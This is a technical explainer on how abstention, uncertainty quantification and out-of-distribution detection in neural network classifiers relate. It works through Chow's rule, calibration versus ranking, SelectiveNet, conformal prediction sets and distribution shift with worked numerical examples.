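# Abstention, uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in neural networks: how the three problems relate and differ

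## What are abstention, uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection?

Abstention, uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection are three ways of handling inputs on which a neural network's answer may be unreliable. A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, normally cannot decline to answer. Its last layer is usually a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, and the class with the largest number becomes the answer. These numbers look like probabilities, but the largest can be high even when the input belongs to none of the classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

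Abstention means withholding a prediction on some inputs. It is also called selective prediction, selective classification or prediction with a reject option. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) means estimating how uncertain a model's prediction is, whether or not the estimate is used. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. "Distribution" here means the process that supplies the data, which determines which inputs appear, how often, and with which labels. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID).

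### Four pictures

Suppose we train a network on photographs to tell cats from dogs. We then show it a clear photograph of a cat, a photograph so blurred that the animal could be either, a cartoon cat, and a picture of an aeroplane.

| Picture | Abstention: answer or withhold? | UQ: what would a good estimate be? | OOD detection: flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | Answer | Close to certain | No |
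| Blurred animal | Withhold, since any answer is a coin toss | About even between cat and dog | No, if the training photographs included blurred ones |
| Cartoon cat | Answer, if the network gets cartoons right | Unsure, for want of cartoons in training | Depends on whether a new style counts or only a new class |
| Aeroplane | Withhold, since both answers are wrong | Very unsure | Yes |

A network that can abstain takes a picture and returns either a class or a refusal. It does well if it refuses few pictures and makes few mistakes on the ones it answers. Scoring it requires knowing whether its answers were right, so whether it should answer or refuse depends on the network as well as the picture. For example, a network should answer on the cartoon cat if it classifies cartoons well, and refuse if it classifies them badly.

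For the same picture, UQ adds to the prediction a probability, a variance, an interval if the prediction is a number, or a set of classes that probably includes the right one. Success is harder to measure because a single picture seldom comes with a label for how unsure the network should have been. Researchers therefore mostly check frequencies over many pictures. For example, about 80% of the pictures that the network calls "cat" with 80% probability should be cats.

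An OOD detector returns a score or a yes-or-no answer about whether the picture came from the training source. It succeeds if it distinguishes pictures from that source from all others, regardless of whether the classifier would have named the animal correctly. The detector does not need a classifier and could be a statistical model of what the training photographs look like, built without labels.

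### Notation, coverage and selective risk

The predictor f assigns the class f(x) to input x. A confidence score κ(x) is a number attached to each input or prediction, where higher values mean more trust. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest class probability that the classifier outputs. A threshold τ turns the score into a selection function g, where g(x) = 1 if κ(x) ≥ τ and g(x) = 0 otherwise. The system returns f(x) when g(x) = 1 and abstains when g(x) = 0. This is essentially the set-up in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), which brought selective classification to deep networks. The sign convention varies across the literature. For example, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) uses a score where lower values mean more trust, and accepts an input when the score is at most τ.

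Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, φ = E[g(x)], where E denotes the average over the distribution of the data. Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs it answers:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

Here y is the true label and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. (Conformal prediction, a UQ method that outputs sets of classes, uses the word "coverage" for something else, the share of sets that contain the true label.)

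Suppose a network classifies ten photographs of cats and dogs. Its confidences, from highest to lowest, are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.76, 0.68, 0.61 and 0.54, and it is wrong on the fourth, eighth and tenth.

| Threshold τ | Answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 22% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
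| 0.92 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.94 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

Raising the threshold usually lowers the risk, but not always. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.92 drops three correct answers but keeps the wrong answer with confidence 0.93, so the risk increases from 14% to 25%. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold, and the area under it (AURC) is a common summary.

On real data, abstaining on some inputs can be a worthwhile way to reduce errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it misclassified about 6.5% of the held-out images. They then set a target of 1% selective risk and searched for a threshold that would meet it. For each candidate threshold, their algorithm counts the mistakes among the accepted images in a labelled sample and computes an upper bound on the true error rate. If the true rate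 were above this bound, so few mistakes would be very unlikely. A binary search looks for a threshold that accepts as many images as possible while keeping the bound below the target. On separate test images, the system answered 78.6% of the time and was wrong on 0.92% of its answers. With a looser target of 5%, it answered 96% of the time.

The guarantee behind these figures holds with probability 99.9%, and it assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. An image of an aeroplane violates that assumption. The formula for selective risk, as it stands, does not cover the image either, because y must be one of the network's classes and "aeroplane" is not among them. We have to decide how to count such images before we can measure how well the system did.

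### Kinds of uncertainty, shift and rejection

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. A million more blurred photographs would leave the blurred animal just as unrecognisable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data can reduce it, as a few thousand cartoons would for the cartoon cat. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about whether the model has the right structure and doubt about whether training found the right parameter values.

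The inputs a system refuses depend on which kind of uncertainty it acts on. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) points out that traditional reject-option predictors consider only aleatoric uncertainty, which is often hard to justify when training data are finite. The paper proposes a predictor that abstains on epistemic uncertainty alone. If trained on enough blurred photographs, such a predictor would classify the blurred animal even if its answer were no better than a coin toss, because it would have nothing left to learn about such images.

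Differences between training and later inputs also come in two kinds. Covariate shift changes the inputs but keeps the correct labels within the known classes, as with the cartoon cat, which is still a cat. Semantic shift introduces inputs from classes the model was never trained on, such as the aeroplane. Researchers call these inputs near OOD when the new class resembles the training classes, as a fox would here, and far OOD when it does not.

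The abstention literature has its own pair of terms, ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, which Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. Ambiguity rejection is abstaining in regions where the model cannot recover the correct relation between input and label. This can happen because the classes overlap, as they do for the blurred animal, or because the model is of the wrong kind, such as a straight line drawn between two classes whose true boundary curves. More data does not help in either case. Novelty rejection is abstaining on an input very different from the training examples. Such inputs occur because no training set covers every situation, and also because of broken sensors, gradual drift in the data, or deliberate attempts to fool the model.

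The two surveys differ on how ambiguity and novelty correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Ruggieri and Pugnana assign ambiguity rejection to aleatoric uncertainty and novelty rejection to uncertainty about the model's parameters. For uncertainty about the model's structure, they suggest choosing between several models instead. Fitting a straight line to a curved boundary is a problem of structure, which they class as epistemic, but Hendrickx and colleagues class it as ambiguity. A reader should therefore check which meaning applies in a given paper.

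Novelty rejection is very similar to OOD detection, and Ruggieri and Pugnana remark that OOD detection methods readily apply to it. The way engineers build novelty and ambiguity rejectors also suggests this similarity. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a filter placed in front of the predictor, with no access to its output, typically serves only for novelty rejection because it can only compare the input with the training data. Ambiguity rejection needs some information from the predictor itself.

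### Where the three fields came from

The reject option is by far the oldest of the three and began with machines for reading printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The optimal machine had one channel for each character and another for rejection. Ruggieri and Pugnana regard a second paper by Chow, published in 1970, as the seminal work on abstention with costs. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state that the optimal rule is to reject when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of error and rejection.

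Researchers also applied the idea to neural networks for character recognition. In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared two ways of rejecting hand-printed characters. One method, closely related to today's MSP, applied a threshold to the network's highest output. The other trained a second network to accept or reject the first network's answers based on all of its outputs.

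Work on uncertainty in neural networks took a different approach, based on Bayesian statistics. In the 1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal, among others, gave a network's weights a probability distribution instead of treating them as fixed numbers to be found by training. Bayes' theorem updates that distribution using the training data, p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D), where θ stands for the weights and D for the training set. A prediction then averages over all the weights that remain plausible, and the spread among their outputs shows how much uncertainty remains given the data. This method does not include a rule for abstaining. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so later researchers looked for approximations that need less computation. In one of these, Monte Carlo dropout, the network runs several times on the same input with random parts switched off each time, and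 the variance of the outputs serves as the uncertainty. Geifman and El-Yaniv noticed that its inventors had not mentioned selective prediction, though the method needed only a threshold to do it, and they used it as one of their two confidence scores.

OOD detection is the youngest of the three problems, at least under that name. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the phrase, though statisticians and engineers had looked for anomalies long before. Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to detect both examples the classifier will get wrong and examples that come from a different distribution than the training data. They proposed the same score for both problems, the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

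They measured it by AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 93% with correct predictions as the positives and wrong ones as the negatives. It was 95% with CIFAR-10 test images as the positives and photographs of various scenes as the negatives. The score's values were misleading when taken at face value, since the CIFAR-10 network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%. The ranking was still informative because right answers on familiar images tended to score even higher.

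The two tasks were easy to treat as one because the same score had performed respectably at both. The paper is not quite consistent about the boundary between them. Its general description of the OOD test counts only correctly classified ID examples as positives, while its image experiments count all ID test examples, including misclassified ones. The first definition therefore leaves misclassified ID examples out of the test. Under the second, a detector should score a misclassified ID example as in-distribution, even though an abstaining classifier should reject it.

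*Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) reviews 76 papers on the reject option in neural networks. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. The preprint's introduction describes uncertainty quantification and OOD detection as "slightly different sub-fields" that also deal with whether a prediction is acceptable. It then refers the reader to existing reviews of each without discussing the relationship further.

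Yet Hasan and colleagues borrow from both fields in the preprint. Their reasons for rejecting an input include class overlap and distance from the training data. The rejection scores they list include an entropy computed with Monte Carlo dropout, which is a UQ method, and distances from clusters of training examples, which would also suit OOD detection. One entry even combines a score for telling right predictions from wrong ones with a score for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The distinction is therefore present in their own list, but they never explain how the fields differ.

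## What does abstention need from an uncertainty estimate?

An accurate uncertainty estimate is not enough to decide whether to show or withhold an answer, because the decision also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a network is right 84% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 84%. Being wrong about one time in six is acceptable for labelling pets in a photo album but not for identifying tumours in medical scans.

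### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs c, which might be the fee of a person who looks at the picture instead. Let p be the probability of the most likely class. Answering with that class is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining costs c whatever the picture shows. Answering is therefore at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, which is the same as

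p ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule. If c = 0.1, the system should answer only when p is at least 0.9. If c = 0.4, it should answer when p is at least 0.6. For a picture with p = 0.84, answering costs 0.16 on average, so the system should abstain when c = 0.1 and answer when c = 0.4. The estimate is the same in both cases. (With two classes p is never below 0.5, so a system that follows the rule never needs to abstain if c is 0.5 or more.)

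We can apply the rule to the ten photographs from the previous section, where the network was wrong on the pictures with confidences 0.93, 0.68 and 0.54.

| Cost of abstaining | Threshold | Answered | Wrong answers | Total cost | Expected cost if the confidences were true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 9 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.77 |

With c = 0.1, refusing all ten photographs would have given a total loss of only 1.0, less than following the rule did. Ten photographs are too few to show that the network's confidences are wrong. But the same result over thousands of photographs would mean that the confidences were too high and that the system therefore answered too often. Chow's rule is optimal when it uses the true probabilities, but a network only estimates them.

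### Ranking and calibration

The penalty for abstaining is often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is unclear what number to assign to the interruption. A user can fix the coverage instead. Suppose a clinic's staff have time to check 30% of the images by hand. The system sorts the images by confidence score, answers on the top 70% and passes the rest to the staff. Only the ranking matters here, so squaring every softmax score would leave the same images in the top 70%.

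A fixed abstention cost c requires more, because the threshold 1 − c is a point on the probability scale. If c = 0.1 and the network reports 0.95 on a group of pictures but is right on only 80% of them, Chow's rule answers on all of them at an average cost of 0.2, twice the cost of abstaining. The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that among inputs with score t, a fraction t of the answers should be right. With enough labelled pictures, one could do without calibration by trying every threshold and keeping the one with the lowest average cost, which amounts to finding the score at which the chance of a right answer passes 1 − c.

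A score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. If a classifier is right on 80% of its inputs and every input gets a score of 0.8, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which inputs to refuse, because it is the same for all of them. If every right answer instead gets 0.52 and every wrong answer 0.51, the score is badly calibrated, since answers scored 0.52 are always right and answers scored 0.51 never are. It is still ideal for abstention, because a threshold between the two values removes every mistake and no right answers.

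| Score | Decision rule | Average cost, c = 0.1 | Average cost, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | Chow's rule | 0.10 (refuses everything) | 0.20 (answers everything) |
| 0.52 if right, 0.51 if wrong | Chow's rule | 0.10 (refuses everything) | 0.40 (refuses everything) |
| 0.52 if right, 0.51 if wrong | Answer above 0.515 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The constant score has a more serious fault than the 0.52/0.51 score. Replacing 0.52 with 1 and 0.51 with 0 makes the latter calibrated as well as ideal, but no such replacement helps the constant score, because any function of a constant is constant.

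The same reasoning applies to many calibration methods, which fit a single map from old scores to new ones after training. If the map is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of the inputs, so the system accepts the same inputs at every coverage, with the same selective risk. Some maps have flat stretches, however. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value and so loses the order within the interval.

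Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, is a partial exception. It divides all of a network's logits (the raw outputs that go into the softmax) by a number T. With two classes, the top probability is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the difference between the two logits. A larger Δ gives a larger probability at any temperature, so changing T never changes how inputs rank by top probability. With more classes, the denominator contains one such exponential for each class other than the top one, and changing T can reverse the ranking of two inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example with three classes.

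| Input | Logits | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Input A has two competing classes with logits moderately below that of its top class. Input B has one competing class with a logit just below that of its top class and another far below. Raising the temperature increases the weight of competing classes relative to the top class, most of all for those with much lower logits. A's top-class probability falls more because both of its competing classes gain a lot of weight, while the closer of B's two was already near its maximum.

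Two inputs can swap order even if their top probabilities are equal at only one temperature, as A and B do between temperatures 1 and 3. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps are very rare because such ties occur only at isolated temperatures, but that does not follow. Experiments are needed to measure how much temperature scaling changes the ranking in practice. Rabanser and Papernot note that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions. One argued that calibration can harm abstention, and another found that temperature scaling can help.

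### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a confidence score falls short by comparing it with a perfect one. A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one, so the right answers would be accepted first. For a classifier that is right on a share a of all inputs, accuracy on the accepted inputs would then be 100% up to coverage a. At any higher coverage φ it would be a/φ, since only wrong answers are left to add. The selective-classification gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage.

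The network was right on seven of the ten photographs, so a = 70%. At 70% coverage the ideal accuracy is 100%. The actual accuracy is six out of seven, or 86%, which leaves a gap of 14 percentage points. At 90% coverage both selectors accept all seven right answers and two wrong ones, so the gap is zero.

Rabanser and Papernot then bound the gap measured on n test inputs by a sum of five terms:

gap(φ) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

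- ε_Bayes is the error rate that the best possible classifier would still have on the accepted inputs. A blurred animal that could equally be a cat or a dog contributes one half.
- ε_approx is the shortfall of the actual classifier, on the accepted inputs, from the best possible one.
- ε_rank is the loss from accepting the wrong inputs. If q(x) is the true probability that the answer on x is right, it equals the average q over the share φ of inputs with the highest q, minus the average q over the inputs the system actually accepts.
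- ε_stat allows for chance in a finite test set. It equals C√(log(1/δ)/n), where C is a constant and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ.
- ε_misc covers imperfect training and any shift between training and test data.

This is useful as a list of causes, but less so as the "error budget" that Rabanser and Papernot call it. In the two-class case, they define ε_approx as the average of |q(x) − η(x)|, where η(x) is the probability that the true class is 1. This formula does not match their description of the term. If an input certainly belongs to class 0 and the classifier correctly puts it there, then q = 1 and η = 0, so the input contributes the largest possible error. Replacing η with the larger of η and 1 − η gives the quantity they describe. But then ε_Bayes and ε_approx already add up to the whole selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. The inequality would hold without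 ε_rank, so we cannot read the terms as separate shares of the gap.

The experiments do not depend on the formula. Rabanser and Papernot varied noise and model capacity on "two moons", an artificial data set whose two classes form interlocking crescents of points. The gap widened when they added noise that spread the crescents into each other, and when they replaced a small neural network with logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary. On photographs, the gap was also wider for weaker networks and for pictures whose labels human annotators disagreed about. No confidence score can remove the part of the gap that comes from noise, because a blurred picture contains no information about which guesses will be right.

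Their calibration experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and three networks of different sizes. Each network had four versions:

- plain MSP
- MSP after temperature scaling
- self-adaptive training, which changes the labels of uncertain examples during training
- a deep ensemble, which averages five networks trained from different random starting points

Rabanser's thesis, which includes the same study, gives the full results. The gap below is averaged over all coverage levels. The calibration error is an average difference between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Lower values are better for both.

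| Version | Small network: gap / calibration error | ResNet-18: gap / calibration error | WideResNet-50: gap / calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

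On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. Temperature scaling can change the ranking in theory, but here it hardly improved it. An ensemble of small networks was less well calibrated than the temperature-scaled network, but its gap was about a quarter smaller. Self-adaptive training also had a smaller gap than temperature scaling, despite a calibration error of 0.116 compared with 0.008.

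Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gains of ensembles and self-adaptive training to better ranking. That is plausible, but the table cannot establish it, because both methods can also change which of the network's answers are right. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge this problem for methods that act during training. The largest difference in the table comes from the choice of network. With plain MSP, moving from the small network to ResNet-18 cut the gap by more than half.

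Rabanser and Papernot also tested the ranking more directly by training a second, small network to predict from a ResNet-18 classifier's internal features whether the classifier would be wrong. If the second network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence score leaves out. On CIFAR-10, the second network gained almost no advantage as the classifier trained further. On CIFAR-100, it gained a large advantage over plain and temperature-scaled MSP, but hardly any over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On photographs of 196 car models, its advantage was small only over the ensemble.

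This result also connects ranking to multicalibration, a stricter kind of calibration that requires a score to be calibrated within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall. Suppose three quarters of the pictures are sharp and the classifier is right on 90% of them, while the rest are blurred and it is right on 50%. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so a constant score of 0.8 is calibrated overall but wrong for both groups. A score calibrated within each group must average 0.9 on the sharp pictures and 0.5 on the blurred ones, so it separates them to some extent. Multicalibration therefore helps abstention, but it requires looking at the input again instead of relabelling the old score.

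The paper and the thesis differ on vector scaling, a calibration method that applies a linear transformation to the logits. The thesis lists it among the ways to improve the ranking. In the paper, Rabanser and Papernot advise against both vector scaling and histogram binning, citing measurements by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both made the ranking worse.

### Training the classifier and selector together

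Adding a threshold to a trained network doesn't change the classifier, which was trained to answer every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) instead trained the classifier together with a selector that decides when to abstain, in *SelectiveNet*. They compare this to an exam with ten questions, one per topic, from which students choose five. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who prepares all ten.

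SelectiveNet is a network with a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head f gives a class. The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers if it is above 0.5. An auxiliary head h also predicts the class, but only during training. The user chooses a target coverage φ* in advance. For m training examples, the selective part of the loss is

L_select = Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σ g(xᵢ) + 32 · max(0, φ* − φ̂)²

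where φ̂ is the average of g(xᵢ), the coverage on those examples.

The fraction is the average loss, with each example weighted by g, which is how fully the selector accepts it. An example with a loss above the current weighted average raises the fraction, so training lowers its g. Examples with g near zero have almost no weight, so the prediction head learns mostly from the examples that the system will answer.

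The fraction alone would reward a selector that accepts only a few very easy examples. The second part of the formula prevents this by penalising coverage below the target. The penalty is zero at or above the target, and with a target of 80% and actual coverage of 70%, it is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32.

Early in training, the network has not yet learned useful features, so its choice of which examples to ignore is close to arbitrary. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that without the auxiliary head h, the network tends to overfit to the wrong subset of examples. The head h has an ordinary loss L_h, averaged over all examples, and the total loss is ½ L_select + ½ L_h. The shared body therefore keeps learning from every example, including those that g rejects.

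On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 0.86% at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for a threshold on the MSP of an ordinary network. At 70% coverage, the risks were 0.32% and 0.42%. These gains require training a separate network for each target coverage, and it is unclear whether the selection head causes them. *Towards Better Selective Classification* argues that methods of this kind do well because their training produces a better classifier, and that selecting by the classifier's own scores works better than using the added selection mechanism.

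The selection head shows that abstention doesn't need a calibrated probability. Its output g(x) is used only to decide whether to predict or abstain, and nothing in the loss makes g(x) = 0.7 mean a 70% chance of being right.

Even that decision needed adjustment, because coverage on new images did not match the target. When Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed for 75%, SelectiveNet answered on 80% of the test images, and an MSP threshold chosen on the training images answered on only 64%. They correct this by taking a separate set of images and moving the threshold on g until the system answers on the desired share. These images need no labels, because coverage does not depend on whether the answers are right. With n images, the true coverage is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 images and δ = 0.05, that is about 2 percentage points.

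### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Controlling the error rate is harder than controlling coverage, because it requires labels. The 2017 algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv, which searches for a threshold that meets a target error rate, relies on an upper bound on the true rate. Suppose that a candidate threshold accepts n images from the labelled sample and that k of the answers are wrong. The bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer mistakes would have only a small probability δ′:

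Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from n. The search tries several thresholds, and each could look good by luck, so the algorithm divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among them. With 5,000 labelled images it tries 13 thresholds, so an overall δ of 0.001 gives δ′ ≈ 0.00008 for each threshold.

The bound is strict. If the system accepts 1,000 images and makes no mistakes, the equation becomes (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = δ′, and b is about 0.94%, so even a perfect record barely guarantees an error rate below 1%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the threshold that met the 1% target had an observed error rate of 0.79% on the labelled sample. The guarantee requires this margin between the observed rate and the target. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of 2% while answering almost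 60% of the time. They counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five.

The bound is valid for any confidence score, calibrated or not, but a score that ranks badly leads to low coverage or to a bound far above the target. With a constant score of 0.8, for instance, the system must accept everything or nothing, so no threshold can bring a 20% error rate down to 1%. The guarantee also applies only to the average error over the accepted images, so a system can satisfy it and still make many mistakes on a rare breed of dog.

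### Prediction sets and abstention

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. It outputs a set of classes instead of one class or a refusal, and the user chooses the error level α, which is how often the set may miss the true class.

One common version uses a trained classifier, a separate sample of, say, 99 labelled pictures, and a measure of how strange a picture looks with a given label, such as one minus the probability that the classifier gives to that label. For each possible label of a new picture, the method counts how many of the 99 pictures look at least as strange with their true labels as the new picture does with that label. It then adds one for the new picture itself and divides by 100 to get the label's p-value. The set contains every label whose p-value is above α.

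When α = 0.1, the set is {cat} if "cat" has a p-value of 0.41 and "dog" has 0.05. It contains both labels if the values are 0.30 and 0.25, and it is empty if they are 0.03 and 0.02.

The guarantee requires the pictures to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the data is equally probable. The new picture with its true label is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks when the pictures are sorted by strangeness (ties aside). Its p-value is 0.1 or lower at most 10% of the time, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This rate is "coverage" in the conformal sense, and it includes all pictures, even those whose sets are uninformative because they list every class.

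*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) turns such a predictor into a two-class classifier that answers when the set has exactly one label and abstains otherwise. The paper treats a set with both labels as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection.

The error rate of the answers is not α. A set with both labels is never wrong, an empty set is always wrong, and the remaining errors must come from single-label sets. If the method misses the true label with probability exactly α, then

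α = P(empty) + P(wrong | single) · P(single)

and the error rate among the answers is

P(wrong | single) = (α − P(empty)) / P(single)

Suppose α = 0.05, 1% of the sets are empty and 30% have a single label. The error rate among the answers is then (0.05 − 0.01)/0.30, or about 13%. A user who thought "95% guaranteed" applied to the answers would expect 5%. According to Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for this rate.

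With a threshold chosen by the 2017 algorithm, the user sets the error rate among the answers and accepts whatever coverage results. In the conformal version, the user sets α, which determines both the error rate and the coverage. Some combinations of error rate and coverage cannot be achieved. On a data set of 1,055 chemicals, a conformal predictor based on nearest neighbours gave single-label sets for at most about 40% of inputs, so the system had to abstain on the rest.

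Treating empty sets as a sign of novelty is also questionable. The formula implies that if a classifier's single-label answers are always right, the share of empty sets must equal α. At α = 0.1, such a classifier would refuse a tenth of familiar pictures as "novel". An empty set means that no label fits well enough to meet the standard set by α, which can happen with familiar input.

The formula is exact only for a version that breaks ties at random and receives the true label after each prediction. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that this version has little practical use, since labels that arrive immediately don't need predicting. When the calibration sample is fixed, the guarantee must be adjusted for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative. In practice, they suggest estimating the error rate from a batch of n unlabelled inputs as (nα − e)/s, where e is the number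 of empty sets and s the number of single-label sets. In their experiments the estimate was noisy for large α, probably because few single-label sets remained.

### When the guarantees lapse

The 2017 algorithm requires independent draws from one distribution, while conformal prediction requires only the slightly weaker condition of exchangeability. Neither condition holds if a hospital replaces its scanner, because the later images then differ systematically from the earlier ones. If a conformal predictor whose only labels are cat and dog is given a picture of an aeroplane, its prediction set cannot contain the right answer and may well be {cat}.

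Rabanser and Papernot measured how distribution shifts affect abstention. In the two-moons experiment, they trained a classifier on the original crescents, then slanted, rotated or moved the test points while keeping their labels. All three changes widened the gap to the ideal selector. A moved point can land where the other class used to be, and the classifier is confident but wrong there. The gap also grew with the severity of artificial corruptions to CIFAR-10 images, including noise, blur and weather effects.

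They also tested a natural shift with Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, where the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The gap was again wider on the new hospital's images. The classes were the same in both hospitals, so the gap widened without any unfamiliar disease. Accuracy usually falls under a shift, but the wider gap means that abstention also became less effective at removing mistakes.

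Coverage is easier to restore than accuracy. An engineer could use unlabelled images from the new hospital to reset the threshold so that the system again answers on 70% of them, but would need labels to know how many of those answers were wrong.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) notes that most earlier work on selective classification assumed that training and deployment data come from the same distribution. It broadens the problem to include covariate-shifted inputs and inputs from unknown classes alongside familiar ones, and the system must decide whether to answer each input.

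## Does a classifier's uncertainty reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier would not need a separate OOD detector if its uncertainty were high on every unfamiliar input. The usual reason for expecting this involves epistemic uncertainty. Many different networks fit the same training data about equally well, and the data force them to give similar answers on nearby inputs. Their answers should diverge on inputs far from the data, where nothing constrains them, so a large divergence should mean that the input is unfamiliar.

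In a much-cited version of this argument, Kendall and Gal (*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, 2017) wrote that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples unlike the training set but aleatoric uncertainty does not. When they tested their networks on a data set they had not trained on, epistemic uncertainty rose considerably and aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant.

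### Splitting entropy into two parts

The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes are equally probable. For an ensemble of M networks with predictions p₁, …, p_M and average prediction p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The expected entropy, which is the average of the members' entropies, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, and represents epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree more.

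Suppose that two networks trained on cats and dogs give the following probabilities, with cat first.

| Picture | Network 1 | Network 2 | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cartoon cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aeroplane | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for both the blurred animal and the cartoon, so a system that abstains when average confidence is low treats them alike. But it would need more training data to classify the cartoon and a sharper photograph to classify the animal.

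Neither measure identifies the aeroplane as unfamiliar. Both networks are confident and agree, perhaps because they learned the same feature for telling cats from dogs and the aeroplane happens to have it. A clear photograph of a cat could produce the same four probabilities, so no score computed from them can tell the two pictures apart.

*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) reports a similar result in astronomy, for an ensemble of six networks that classifies the spectra of transients, objects in the sky that appear or brighten for a limited time. The ensemble's mutual information detected anomalous objects with an AUROC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.996 for a separate detector built for the purpose. The six networks agreed about some objects that were far from every known class.

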